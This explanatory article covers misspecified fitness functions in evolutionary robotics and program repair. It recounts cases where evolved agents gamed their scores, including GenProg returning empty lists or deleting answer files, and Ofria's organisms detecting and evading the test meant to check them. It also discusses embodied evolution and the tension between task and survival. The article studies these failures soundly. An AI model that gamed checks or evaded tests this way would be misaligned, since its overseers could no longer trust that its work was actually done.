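# Misspecified fitness criteria in evolutionary robotics and the robustness of evolved agents

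## What is a fitness function, and when does it measure the wrong thing?

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed robots through repeated variation and selection. A computer program tests each robot in a population, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the process. The program uses a score, called the fitness function, to choose which robots to copy. Most experiments evolve only the controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions, but some also evolve the body. The first successful experiments date from the early 1990s, and most work since has used small wheeled robots in small arenas, on tasks such as avoiding walls, driving towards a light or collecting objects.

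Evolutionary robotics is appealing because the designer has to state what counts as success but need not know how to achieve it. But selection acts on the score as written, which may not match what the designer had in mind.

### One run, step by step

In *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, Reil and Husbands (2002) simulated a pair of legs joined by a link, with hips and knees but no feet, and evolved a network of ten artificial neurons to drive them.

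1. **Random genomes.** A genome is the list of numbers that encodes a candidate. Here it holds the strengths of the connections between the neurons, plus a time constant and a bias for each neuron. The program fills 50 genomes with random values.
2. **Evaluation.** The program builds a network from each genome, stands the biped upright on flat ground and runs the simulation for up to 50 seconds. If the centre of gravity sinks below a set height, the trial stops. Fitness is the distance from the starting point at the moment the trial ends.
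3. **Selection.** The program ranks the 50 candidates, discards the bottom half and fills the empty places with copies of the top half.
4. **Mutation.** It changes, on average, one number per genome, usually by a small amount. (Many other experiments also use crossover, which mixes the genomes of two parents.)
5. **Repetition.** The new population goes back to step 2, for 120 generations.

Reil and Husbands ran this process 100 times. In ten of the runs, the best final walker stayed up for the full 50 seconds, and these walkers covered 20.6 metres on average. In the other ninety, the best walker fell after an average of 7.9 metres.

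Selection uses only one number per candidate from the trial, so the exact definition of the score matters a good deal. A biped that walks in circles does well on total distance covered but badly on distance from the start. All the evolved controllers walked in a straight line, but the score did not depend on which way the biped faced or how evenly it stepped, and some walked backwards while others had lopsided strides.

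### Designed scores and natural selection

A fitness criterion is misspecified when the candidates it scores highest are not the ones its designer wanted. Natural selection cannot be misspecified in this sense, because it has no designer and nobody computes a score. Biologists measure an animal's fitness after the fact by counting its offspring, and that count reflects everything that affected the animal's survival and breeding, whether or not anyone thought of it.

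Robots that score well on a designed fitness function may still be bad at surviving or reproducing. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux et al., 2015) gives the example of robots that patrol an area. Spreading out helps them cover the ground, but it makes reproducing harder if they can only reproduce when they meet. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) surveys work on real robots and sorts fitness functions by the knowledge that goes into them. Nelson and colleagues also hold that fitness for a specific task is in many ways at odds with survival in a complex environment.

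One reason not to select for survival directly is that it would destroy many robots. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if half of a population of 50 robots broke down in each generation, 2,500 would be wrecked after 100 generations. Simulation avoids this loss, but many simulations of "survival" count the food or energy tokens an agent picks up, which is still a score chosen by the designer. A few experimenters have since let robots reproduce without giving them a task, but most of the field still uses a designed score.

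### How much of the answer the score already contains

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven types by how much the designer had to know about the solution to write them. They chose this criterion because, if the function already specifies the solution, evolution has merely tuned a human design and little of the resulting behaviour is new.

| Type of fitness function | Prior knowledge | What earns a high score |
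|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Reproducing known correct outputs, such as recordings of a human driving the robot |
| Behavioural | High | Acting in a prescribed way, such as turning when the front sensors detect something close |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple skill at first; once it has evolved, the designer changes the score to demand a harder one |
| Tailored | Moderate | A mixture of outcome and behaviour, such as reaching a light plus time spent facing it |
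| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same outcome throughout, in surroundings that the designer makes harder in stages |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing better than other evolving robots in the same arena, such as prey that evade capture for longer |
| Aggregate | Very low | The outcome alone, such as the number of objects in the nest when the trial ends |

The difference between behaviour and outcome is easiest to see where both kinds of score have produced the same skill. In 1996 Floreano and Mondada evolved a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5 cm across, to drive round a maze-like loop without touching the walls. At each moment the robot earned

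f = mean(v_l, v_r) × (1 − √|v_l − v_r|) × (1 − s),

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right motors and s is the strongest reading from the infrared sensors, which rises near a wall. The three factors reward speed, straight driving and keeping clear of obstacles. This is a behavioural score: no factor measures whether the robot gets anywhere. Hoffmann and Montealegre, in 2001, gave a LEGO robot on a similar circuit nothing but the length of the path it had driven, as measured by an odometer. Both experiments worked. The LEGO robot ended up slightly faster than a controller written by hand for the same job.

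Behavioural and tailored scores made up by far the largest group in the survey, even though outcome scores work and presuppose so little, because of the bootstrap problem. Random controllers asked to find scattered objects and carry them to a nest will almost certainly all score zero, which leaves no differences for selection to act on. Designers therefore add hints to the score. When Reil and Husbands also rewarded rhythmic activity in the network, the share of successful runs rose from 10% to 80%, although the saving in computing time was much smaller because the failed runs had been ending early anyway. *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) compares four of the seven types in simulation, on obstacle avoidance and homing tasks, and confirms that more prior knowledge can make a task easier to evolve.

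Hints can reward the wrong behavior. If a robot is rewarded for closeness to a light in a building full of corridors, the robot nearest the light in a straight line may be in a dead end. Outcome scores fail when a robot can achieve the outcome in an unintended way. Macinnes and Di Paolo, who evolved walking LEGO robots, including their bodies, let each robot settle before measuring distance, because otherwise it could gain ground just by falling over. Nelson and colleagues note that even this precaution makes the score "tailored" to a small degree.

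### Scoring an outcome: two robots and a one-bit signal

When a researcher wants to study the behaviour itself, the choice between the two kinds of score determines what the experiment can show. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) asked when robots evolve to communicate. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots used in teaching and research, move about a square arena 1 metre wide. The arena contains a circular food zone with a 10 cm radius, which a robot can detect only by driving over it. Each robot can switch a signal on or off, and its partner perceives only the signal's direction and strength.

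Fitness is the fraction of a 60-second episode that each robot spends over the food, averaged over both robots and six episodes. Robots get no direct credit for signalling or for approaching their partner. If the fitness function had rewarded signalling directly, it would have been impossible to tell whether communication evolved because it was useful or because of the reward.

The results bear the decision out. In one run Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food. They reached a score of 0.93, and the signal died out completely by generation 90. Without the compass, three separate runs ended with nearly equal scores, between 0.57 and 0.60, and three different habits:

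- In one, the robots signalled in 96% of the time steps they spent on the food and 1% of those they spent off it, so that the signal in effect meant "food here". Switching it off cut the score from 0.59 to 0.46.
- In another they never signalled, and each searched alone.
- In the last they signalled almost constantly while off the food and less while on it, like a beacon that shows where the partner is.

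A bonus per signal would have favoured the beacon, which was the worst of the three habits when the task got harder. In runs that evolved from the start in an arena 1.5 metres wide, the "food here" pair scored 0.55, the silent pair 0.39 and the beacon pair 0.23. All three habits evolved under a plain outcome score, though with three runs per condition, all in simulation, these figures cannot show how often each one evolves.

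Floreano and Urzelai had made a similar choice long before in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*. Their robot has to cross a black patch to switch on a lamp and then wait under the lamp. The score counts only the time it spends under the lit lamp, so a robot that completes only half the sequence gets zero.

### Three faults

W(a, c) is how good agent *a* is in condition *c* by the designer's own standards, and S(a, c) is the score it earns there. Selection favours agents with a high average S across whichever conditions the trials include. This can go wrong in three ways.

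**The score has a loophole.** Some unintended behaviour earns a high S although W is low. In a well-known example, Karl Sims wanted his simulated creatures to walk, but they evolved to be tall and topple over instead.

**The score S omits a quality that W depends on.** The lopsided bipeds are a mild example, because distance walked does not measure how even the stride is.

**The score is right, but the trials sample too few conditions.** S and W agree, but the agent still performs worse than expected in conditions the trials didn't include. The silent e-pucks from the small arena scored as well as the others there, but lost 36% of their score when Montes-Gonzalez moved them to the larger one, while the "food here" pair lost 5%.

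Thin sampling and loopholes need different repairs. More varied trials help with thin sampling but may not fix a loophole, because a tall creature can still score by falling over in many different arenas. Rewriting the score closes a loophole, but it would not have revealed the weakness of the silent e-pucks, because time over food was already the right thing to measure.

When agents are scored on only a few episodes, a high score can also be partly luck. The best e-puck team in a generation was ranked on six episodes, and some of its success was luck. Montes-Gonzalez therefore chose each run's champion from the last ten generations using 12 new episodes, then tested it on 100 more. Testing finished agents under conditions that played no part in their selection is called post-evaluation, and without it a training score is hard to interpret.

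The reality gap, which is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a physical robot, can come from either a loophole or thin sampling. No simulator is perfect, and Doncieux and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to exploit every inaccuracy. If the controller scores well because of an error in the simulated physics, it has exploited a loophole. If it does the task as intended but has adapted too closely to one version of the physics, the problem is thin sampling. A failure on the real robot isn't enough to determine which of the two occurred.

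A run can fail even when the score is well specified. Lehman and Stanley found in 2011 that selecting for novel behaviour could produce better solutions than selecting for performance, even though they still used the performance measure to recognise a solution. The measure could identify solutions but was poor at guiding the search towards them. The bootstrap problem is a similar failure, in which the best-scoring candidates are the ones the designer wanted but the search does not reach them.

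### Robust to what?

Robustness is how well performance holds up under change, but the term means little unless we specify what changes. It could be the environment, such as the light, the layout of the arena, or the behaviour of other agents. It could also be the robot's body, as when a sensor drifts, a motor weakens, or someone moves the controller to a different robot, or the genome, which changes through mutation.

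Floreano and Urzelai argue that evolved controllers are especially vulnerable to changes in their surroundings, because they often rely on regularities that no outside observer would have predicted. One robot that had evolved to tell shapes apart did so by comparing the readings of two light receptors that happened to be in useful places, with almost no image processing. This method is fast and needs little computation, but it may stop working if the lighting changes or a receptor moves.

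An agent that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the e-pucks' wheels unequal gains and tripled their sensor noise, which amounts to giving them a slightly different body, every champion lost less than 15% of its score. In the larger arena, some of the same champions lost more than 30%.

Robustness of the genome also matters because evolution proceeds by mutation and stalls if nearly every mutation is ruinous. Doncieux and colleagues describe this requirement in terms of viability, an agent's ability to keep operating. A mutation that adds a leg to a robot requires new control circuits to move it, but should not also break the vision system. The e-puck tests provide no evidence about robustness to mutation, because every champion ran with its genome unchanged.

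## How do evolved agents score well without doing what was wanted?

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the people who ran the experiments, including one about the creatures that toppled over when Karl Sims wanted them to walk. Most of the anecdotes had circulated only by word of mouth, because researchers tend to fix a faulty score and then publish the run that worked. For many cases, the paper gives the score, the behaviour that won and the repair. The fault was sometimes in the score, sometimes in the simulator and sometimes in the way the researchers had set up the trials.

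### Faults in the score

In 1994 Sims evolved creatures built from connected blocks, along with the neural networks that drove their joints. He scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The winners were tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. When a rigid tower tips about its foot, its centre of gravity moves sideways by roughly half its height, so a creature could raise its score just by growing taller. Some also somersaulted, which took them further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement, and Macinnes and Di Paolo later did the same with their LEGO robots.

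Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, but some scored well without jumping on both of the measures he tried. In work published in 2008, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then measured how far the creature's lowest block got from the ground, so that standing still would score almost nothing. Some of the new creatures improved on the old jumps nearly tenfold, but when he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. These creatures kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. Both scores measured height, which was easier to gain with a long body than with a jump. Lehman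 and colleagues record no third version of the score.

The same thing happens when the evolving candidates are computer programs. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. The user writes a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and the tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

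In one GenProg experiment, the test function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the function then gave every candidate a perfect score. In another project, the researchers capped processor time to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. The researchers responded by rewriting the score or forbidding particular actions, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

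A score can also leave out a requirement so obvious to experts that nobody thinks to write it down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that did twice as well as two designs previously thought close to optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Faults in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to it. Controllers scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little mechanical stress on the plane, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They were braking with enormous force. The number representing the force was too large for the computer to store and rolled over, sometimes to zero, so the simulator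 registered no stress and the controller got a perfect score. Feldt's scoring criteria were reasonable, but the force calculation needed fixing. He later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

One way to tell a faulty score from a faulty simulator is to ask how the same behaviour would score if the physics were right. A tall creature that falls over would still score well on average velocity on real ground, so the fault is in the score. Feldt's controllers exploited a faulty simulator, since they would have wrecked a real aircraft and scored badly.

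The collection has several more cases in which the simulated physics was wrong:

| Experiment | Error in the software | Behaviour that won | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimming creatures | Errors in the motion calculation built up during fast movement | Twitching small body parts, which gave impossible speeds | A patch to the simulator |
| Soft robots evolved by Cheney and colleagues | The simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with few cells, so cells could sink into the ground between steps | Shrinking to a few cells and vibrating along as the simulator pushed them back out | More damping at the ground, a larger minimum body and a new time-step rule |
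| Robots in the video game NERO | A little-known bug in the game engine | A wiggle that carried them straight up walls | A fix that made them walk round the walls |

Researchers can patch simulator errors or mask them with noise, but loopholes remain even when evolution runs on real hardware. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved on a physical board in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady wave, and had deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set its rhythm. Their score rewarded a measurable signal, a frequency of 25 kHz, and steadiness over a two-millisecond sample. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. It was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying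 signals from nearby computers that happened to stay steady for two milliseconds. It scored well because the sample was too short and any output, even noise, earned credit.

Sometimes the same formula serves as both the score and the simulator, so it is hard to tell which is at fault. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The best one placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next run found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

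### Faults in the trials

In a study published in 2015, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetime. They presented each network with objects several times and rewarded or punished it for eating them. Which objects were edible changed at random every generation, so a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn it. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input.

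The networks could score well without telling food from poison because the two always alternated. A network could be right every time by eating every other item. If food and poison had been equally likely at each step, this habit would have been right only half the time. The trials sampled only one kind of sequence, and the researchers fixed this by shuffling the order.

Charles Ofria tried to keep digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves and compete with one another, from evolving faster replication. He tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. This time, organisms evolved that sometimes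 skipped, at random, the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by dropping the separate test, tracking replication rates along each line of descent, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Why the loophole is often easier to find

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the intended outcome. This matters because evolution starts from random genomes. Suppose a fraction p of all possible genomes exploits the loophole and a fraction q produces the intended behaviour. A search that drew genomes at random would find the loophole first with probability p/(p + q), which is 99% if loophole genomes are a hundred times as common. Evolution does not draw at random, but it is still more likely to find a behaviour that many genomes produce.

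Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw evolution produce an unplanned but harmless behaviour in real robots. Their robots had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. The textbook wiring for such a robot steers it smoothly towards a light, but many of the evolved robots got there by spinning in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance needed for the textbook solution. Search favours behaviours that are easy to find, whether or not the designer would approve of them. In this case the robots still reached the light, as the researchers wanted, and spinning was the better method. It worked even at high motor speeds, coped with hardware differences between robots, and got stuck in corners less often.

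Loopholes can also be easier to improve step by step. A creature that covers distance by toppling goes a little farther with each increase in height. Walking brings much less gradual gains, since a creature whose legs move at the wrong moments may get nowhere. Selection also compares only candidates that exist at the same time, so an early toppler has to beat only clumsy early walkers. Once its descendants fill the population, a new walker has to compete with a well-developed toppler.

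Some loopholes are hard to find. In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves on the first level after which the platforms start to blink and the game keeps awarding points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Selection favors a loophole like this because it scores so highly. People had played the game for decades, and even its original developers did not know about the bug, although they had worked on a slightly different version.

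### How common are loopholes?

The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues shows that loopholes turn up in many unrelated systems, from virtual creatures to software repair. It cannot show how common they are, and Lehman and colleagues do not claim that it does. They advertised on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only two of the four groups of anecdotes are about faulty scores and bugs, so the 32 is not a count of loopholes. The other two groups are about legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers and resemblances to living things. A rate would also require knowing how many experiments ran without trouble, which nobody knows.

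It is unclear which way the selection of cases misleads. Choosing the most striking stories makes loopholes look more dramatic than they usually are, but the literature may also make the problem look rarer than it is. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that experimenters tend to see a failed score as their own mistake and leave it out of the paper. Lehman and colleagues think that digital evolution most often surprises researchers, probably, through the gap between what they meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed opinion based on long experience, and they suggested surveying practitioners to find out how common surprises are. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues adds 26 cases from across machine learning, but it is also a curated collection, so it shows that the problem is widespread without showing how often it occurs.

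The closest thing to a rate for how often this happens comes from program repair and predates the collection. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. A patch was supposed to count only if the patched program gave correct outputs on all the tests. Most of the reported patches failed even this standard, but had been accepted because the software that checked them had errors. The overwhelming majority of the reported patches were not correct repairs, and amounted to a single change that deleted some of the program's functionality.

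Deleting code is a small edit, and it doesn't lower a patch's score if the tests never exercise the deleted part. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can only delete functionality, and that it produced at least as many correct patches as the three systems they had examined. This fits the idea that search finds simple solutions first. The 2019 paper also describes a separate evaluation of GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs. Patches that fitted the tests too closely often broke functions that the tests barely covered, and test suites with better coverage led to better patches.

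These studies measure how often one family of programs failed under one kind of score. We can infer little from them about how often an evolved robot will do the same, since a robot usually cannot raise its score by deleting part of the task.

### Repairing one loophole at a time

In practice, researchers run the experiment, look at the winners, change whatever allowed any unwanted behavior, and run it again. This has often worked. Sims's creatures went on to evolve real locomotion, GenProg produced good repairs, and shuffling the food was enough for Ellefsen and colleagues. Each loophole also reveals a requirement that would have been hard to think of in advance, or a bug that would have spoiled later experiments. In simulation, a failed run wastes little more than time.

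A patch rules out one behaviour but leaves the search free to find another. Krcah's second score also had a loophole, Ofria needed three attempts, and the physicists working with Punch gave up after two. Dharna and colleagues describe similar sequences in agents trained by reward. In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders first won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The designers enclosed the playing area and penalised leaving it. Later the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes over the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out of the area through a corner of the wall.

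Experimenters usually stop patching a fitness function when the winning candidates look right. That is a reason to trust those candidates, but a weaker reason to trust the fitness function, because candidates in another run might exploit a loophole that didn't show up in this one. Lehman adds that this trial and error is much less attractive outside simulation. A robot evolving among people in an office may do some damage before anyone corrects its fitness function.

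Someone has to notice each loophole, and researchers did so in different ways. Krcah watched his creatures move. Feldt became suspicious because success came too quickly. Ellefsen and colleagues saw that their networks had hardly any connections. In a study of underground rock layers, Marc Schoenauer and his co-workers were delighted with their method's high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and said that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept them. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to check regularly what their simulated agents are doing and to think like an adversary when designing a score. This will catch a creature that falls over, but it is less likely to catch a behaviour that scores only moderately well and looks about right. Loopholes that nobody noticed could not have been submitted to the collection.

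Software can detect some solutions that score well without doing what was wanted. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) presents a method that identifies incorrect patches by comparing how programs execute. On a set of 139 patches from several repair systems, it filtered out 56.3% of the incorrect patches and none of the correct ones.

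## Does selecting for a task cost robots their survival or their other abilities?

A robot can do exactly what its score rewards and still wear itself out, because the score may leave out what the robot needs to keep running. For example, a robot evolved to collect ore may collect it well but never recharge its battery, and if the trials are short, the score will not show the problem. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, distinguish between usefulness, which means performing the tasks the user has set, and viability, which means keeping the battery charged and the body intact.

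The conflict matters most in embodied evolution, where the evolutionary algorithm runs on the robots while they work. The robots pass genomes to one another over short distances, without a central computer to rank the candidates and copy the best, so a robot has offspring only if it is running and close to others. Haasdijk and colleagues describe two ways a task can interfere. Robots may neglect their batteries because they are busy with the task, or they may move too far apart to exchange genomes, as when they spread out to patrol an area. A purely task-driven algorithm may then fail altogether, because it cannot set the task aside until the robots have learned to survive.

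Usefulness and viability can also go together. In Richard Watson's early work on embodied evolution, every robot had to find the same target. Doing the task brought the robots together, and they exchanged genomes as a by-product. Whether selecting for a task makes robots less likely to survive therefore depends on the task and the environment.

### Evolution without a task score

To find out what a task score costs, researchers need robots that evolve without one for comparison. Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, introduced an algorithm that works this way. They called it mEDEA, for "minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation". Every robot runs the same procedure:

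1. The robot drives around for a fixed lifetime under the control of its current genome, and broadcasts that genome to any robot nearby.
2. Meanwhile it stores the genomes that other robots broadcast to it.
3. At the end of its lifetime it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it and starts again.
4. If it has received no genomes, it stands still until a passing robot supplies one.

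Selection occurs even though nobody computes a score and each robot chooses its next genome at random. A genome that brings its robot close to many others ends up in many of the lists from which robots choose, while a genome whose robot stands still or runs out of energy ends up in few. A poor genome may be chosen once by luck, but a family of related poor genomes is unlikely to keep being chosen for long.

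Bredeche and Montanier tested the algorithm on 100 simulated robots in an arena with obstacles. For the first 75 generations, energy was free and a robot only had to meet another robot. After that, without warning, each robot used one unit of energy per time step and could store at most 400 units, exactly enough for one generation. It could gain 100 units by driving to a food item, but food grew back up to ten times more slowly when most of the population was active.

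The number of active robots dropped after the change but soon recovered. Before the change, the robots typically avoided obstacles and explored little. Afterwards they travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out, and under some conditions they drove towards food they detected. In 3 of the 100 runs, the whole population died out.

Without a score to track, Bredeche and Montanier could not easily tell whether later genomes were better, so they staged contests between generations. They took one random genome from each of ten generations, loaded each into ten robots, switched off mutation and let the genomes spread for 100 generations. Over more than 1,000 contests, genomes from later generations tended to end up in more of the robots.

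This is good evidence that robots can adapt to a harsher environment without anyone telling them what has changed. But the simulation helped by giving robots that ran out of energy enough to wait for a new genome. With real robots, a person would have to do this. The number of active robots also stayed well below 100 after the recovery.

A designed score can help robots survive. Steyven (2017), in *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, added an explicit measure of relative fitness to mEDEA. In one version the measure influenced how genomes spread, and in another it guided how a robot chose among the genomes it had received. Both versions made the swarm better at maintaining its energy over long periods. Having a score therefore does not in itself harm survival, so any harm must come from what the score measures.

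### Adding a task

Haasdijk and colleagues wanted robots to perform tasks for a user without losing what they had gained from mEDEA. In an evolutionary algorithm, survivor selection determines which candidates stay in the population, and parent selection determines which ones reproduce. Their framework, MONEE (multi-objective and open-ended evolution), leaves survivor selection to the environment and bases parent selection on the task.

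MONEE changes mEDEA in two ways. First, when a robot's lifetime ends, it stops and becomes an "egg", which collects genomes from passing robots for a fixed period. Second, each genome arrives with a count of the credits its robot has earned by doing the task. The egg ranks the genomes by credits, and higher-ranked genomes are more likely to become the parent of its next controller. Passing robots keep their credits, because the egg receives only a copy of the count. A robot therefore has to reach eggs to have offspring, and its chances are better if it has done more of the task than the other robots that reached them.

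The experiment used 100 simulated e-pucks in a square arena about 330 robot lengths wide, with obstacles, 150 green pucks and 150 red ones. A robot collected a puck by driving over it, and a new one immediately appeared in a random place. Separate sensors detected each colour, so the robots had to evolve a separate response to each. A lifetime lasted about 2,000 time steps, the egg phase lasted 200, and a run lasted a million. Haasdijk and colleagues ran MONEE 64 times and compared it with mEDEA, in which the eggs ignored the credits and chose a genome at random.

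The MONEE populations collected few pucks for the first 100,000 steps, but then the number rose quickly and was still rising at the end. The mEDEA populations collected far fewer, and only by accidentally running over them. Yet genomes spread equally well in both. Each population levelled off at about 40 transmissions to eggs per 1,000 steps, not counting repeats, and MONEE reached that level slightly sooner. Haasdijk and colleagues conclude that the robots had learned the task without compromising their adaptation to the environment.

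That conclusion holds only for a mild environment. "Viability" meant the number of genomes that reached eggs. Lifetimes were fixed, so no robot could shorten its life by working too hard. The task and the environment also favoured much the same behaviour, since a robot that drives around a lot finds more eggs and more pucks. Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge that the task and the environment did not conflict in this setup, and call for experiments in which they do.

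The experiment compared selection by the environment with selection by the environment and the task together, but it had no population selected on the task alone. To test whether pure task selection harms viability, a central program would have to copy the best collectors whether or not they had met an egg. If their descendants were worse at reaching eggs, the decline would measure the harm done by selecting for the task alone. The claim that purely task-driven evolution can fail is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

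Haasdijk and colleagues tried to measure how strongly each requirement affected a robot's chances of having offspring. They tested whether robots above the median for distance travelled were more likely to have offspring than those below it, then did the same for pucks collected. At first distance mattered a little and pucks hardly at all. Both became much more important between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. Distance became important slightly earlier, but pucks mattered more from about step 200,000. This suggests that the robots learned to get around before they learned the task. But the researchers acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate, because a robot that collects more pucks usually travels farther too.

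The strength of selection for the task also depended on settings unrelated to the task. Halving the robots' lifetime increased the strength of selection by orders of magnitude. A robot that merely wanders will run over a fair number of pucks in a long life, so a robot that seeks them out stands out more clearly in a short one.

### Pucks that shorten life

A year later, Haasdijk (2015) tested the conflict directly in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*. He kept the arena and the 100 robots but used poisonous pucks of one colour. Each puck a robot collected cut its remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage. With a 10% penalty, a robot with 1,000 steps left would drop to 900 after one puck and to 810 if it immediately took another.

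The penalty for each puck was 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the robot's remaining life, with 32 runs at each level. Collecting five pucks in quick succession leaves a robot with 90% of its remaining life at the 2% level, 33% at the 20% level and 3% at the 50% level. A puck takes away fewer steps late in life than early on, so robots might have evolved to wait before collecting any, but they had no sense of their own age and so could not.

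Each egg chose a parent by binary tournament, drawing two of its genomes at random and keeping the one whose robot had collected more pucks. In the control runs, eggs chose a parent at random, regardless of pucks collected. In those runs, collecting a poisonous puck shortened a robot's life without making its genome more likely to be chosen.

The control populations learned to avoid the pucks when they were poisonous, but the populations selected for the task kept collecting them. Even at the 50% level, they gathered many more than the control robots did when the pucks were harmless. Their total fell as the penalty rose, partly because robots with shorter lives spent more of their time as eggs, which cannot collect anything. Haasdijk corrected for this by dividing the pucks each robot had collected by the length of its active life. Up to the 20% level, this rate reached the same level as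 with harmless pucks. It dropped clearly only at 50%, and the drop was modest.

This is the most direct evidence here that selecting for a task can reduce how long robots survive. The control robots show that evolution could produce puck avoidance in this arena, but with the task score in place, robots evolved behavior that shortened their lives.

Haasdijk was surprised, because a robot that dies early reaches fewer eggs, and its pucks count only in the eggs it reaches. The tournament helps explain the result, because a robot that avoids every puck may reach the most eggs but loses every comparison with a robot that has collected even one. A robot that collects pucks and reaches half as many eggs as its rival will have as many offspring if it is chosen twice as often in each egg.

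To compare the two pressures, Haasdijk calculated Kendall's τ, a measure of how well one ranking matches another. It is 1 when the robots with more pucks always have more offspring, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. In the control runs, where Haasdijk used distance travelled in place of pucks, τ stayed around 0.1. For the task, it was clearly higher than that at penalties up to 20%, and slightly higher at 50%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate populations and distance is only one of the things that help a robot spread its genome. Avoiding poisonous pucks also helps, where there are any.

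Haasdijk concludes that the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two pressures, and that even a small difference can let one outweigh the other. If so, the result reflects the tournament as much as the task. The robots might have evolved to be more cautious if the eggs had given good collectors only a slight advantage, but the experiment did not vary that advantage.

The harm was also milder than the loss of a real robot. When a controller's life ended, the robot's body waited 200 steps as an egg and could then start again with a new controller. A real robot that ruined its battery or motors might not start again. As in 2014, no population evolved under the task score alone, so the experiment cannot show whether selection by the environment protected the robots from greater harm.

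### Two tasks and one total

Other abilities can suffer in the same way as survival. If a user wants both green and red pucks, the total number a robot collects doesn't show the balance between the colours. Haasdijk and colleagues gave MONEE a "market mechanism" to keep the population working on every task. Each egg sets an exchange rate for each task, which makes credits worth more when they are scarcer.

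Write C_t(g) for the credits that genome g brings for task t, C_t for the credits that all the genomes in the egg bring for that task, and C for their credits across all tasks. The exchange rate for task t is

R_t = C / C_t,

and the egg ranks each genome by the sum of R_t × C_t(g) over all tasks. Suppose an egg has received three genomes, whose robots collected 16 green pucks and 4 red ones between them. Green credits are then worth 20/16 = 1.25 each, and red credits 20/4 = 5.

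| Genome | Green pucks | Red pucks | Plain total | Value at the exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 12.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17.5 |

Genome A has the highest plain total, but the market reverses the order and ranks genome C first because its robot collected most of the scarce red pucks. The egg computes this ranking using only the credits attached to the genomes it has received.

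In the standard arena, the market made little difference. About half the pucks the robots collected were green with or without it. The share was somewhat closer to half with the market, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A plain total of pucks was good enough here because a robot could collect both colours as easily as one.

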